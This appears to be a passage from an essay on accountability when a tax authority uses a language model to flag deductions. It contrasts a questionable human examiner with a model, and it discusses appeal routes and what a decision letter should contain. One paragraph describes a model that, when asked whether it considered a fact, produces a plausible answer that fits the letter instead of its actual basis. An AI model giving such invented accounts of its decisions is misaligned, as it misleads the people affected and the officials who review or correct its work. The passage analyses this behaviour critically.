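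Critics of the comparison object instead that a taxpayer can question an examiner. If the freelancer's bed arrived in January, after the end of the tax year, her representative could ask the examiner whether he had checked the delivery date. He could admit that he hadn't, or he could claim that he had, but then he would have to explain why his notes don't mention it. He might lose his job for lying. His memory may be poor and his reasons may be partly invented, but he was there, and his answer commits him to a claim that others can check.

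A model has no memory of the earlier run beyond the text someone gives it. If the authority pastes in the refusal letter and asks whether the model considered the delivery date, the model generates new text that fits the letter. The answer may be yes because a careful decision-maker would have considered the date. Asking again could produce a different answer, and neither answer would lead to a penalty.

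This is an advantage of human decisions, but institutions often fail to provide it. Elsbury told the tribunal that small companies had to write to a central HMRC address and had no named caseworker, telephone calls or meetings. He knew of some with claims of £5,000 to £10,000 that had repaid the relief with interest because arguing would have cost too much. At the IRS, managers reviewed one live chat per employee each month, but TIGTA found these reviews couldn't count towards anyone's performance appraisal. The IRS said it had since changed this.

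A fair comparison would therefore be between a model and the examiner the freelancer can reach. An anonymous letter from a person gives her little more to question than one from a model. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must let people challenge a decision effectively. Both letters fail that test if they say only that the deduction "does not meet the requirements".

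A sufficient letter would state that the room contained a bed, that guests slept there during the tax year, that the law requires exclusive use for work, and that the authority had removed $1,500 from the freelancer's deductions. It would also name an official who could reconsider the decision. She could then send the delivery receipt for the bed. If the official considered the receipt and made a fresh decision, whatever led the model to flag the deduction would no longer affect her tax.

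The model's basis for selecting her return would still matter if she believed it was her occupation or surname. The official could have a good legal reason for refusing the deduction without knowing why her return was selected for review when others with the same deduction were not. Finding out would require tests on many returns, which the authority could run but she could not.
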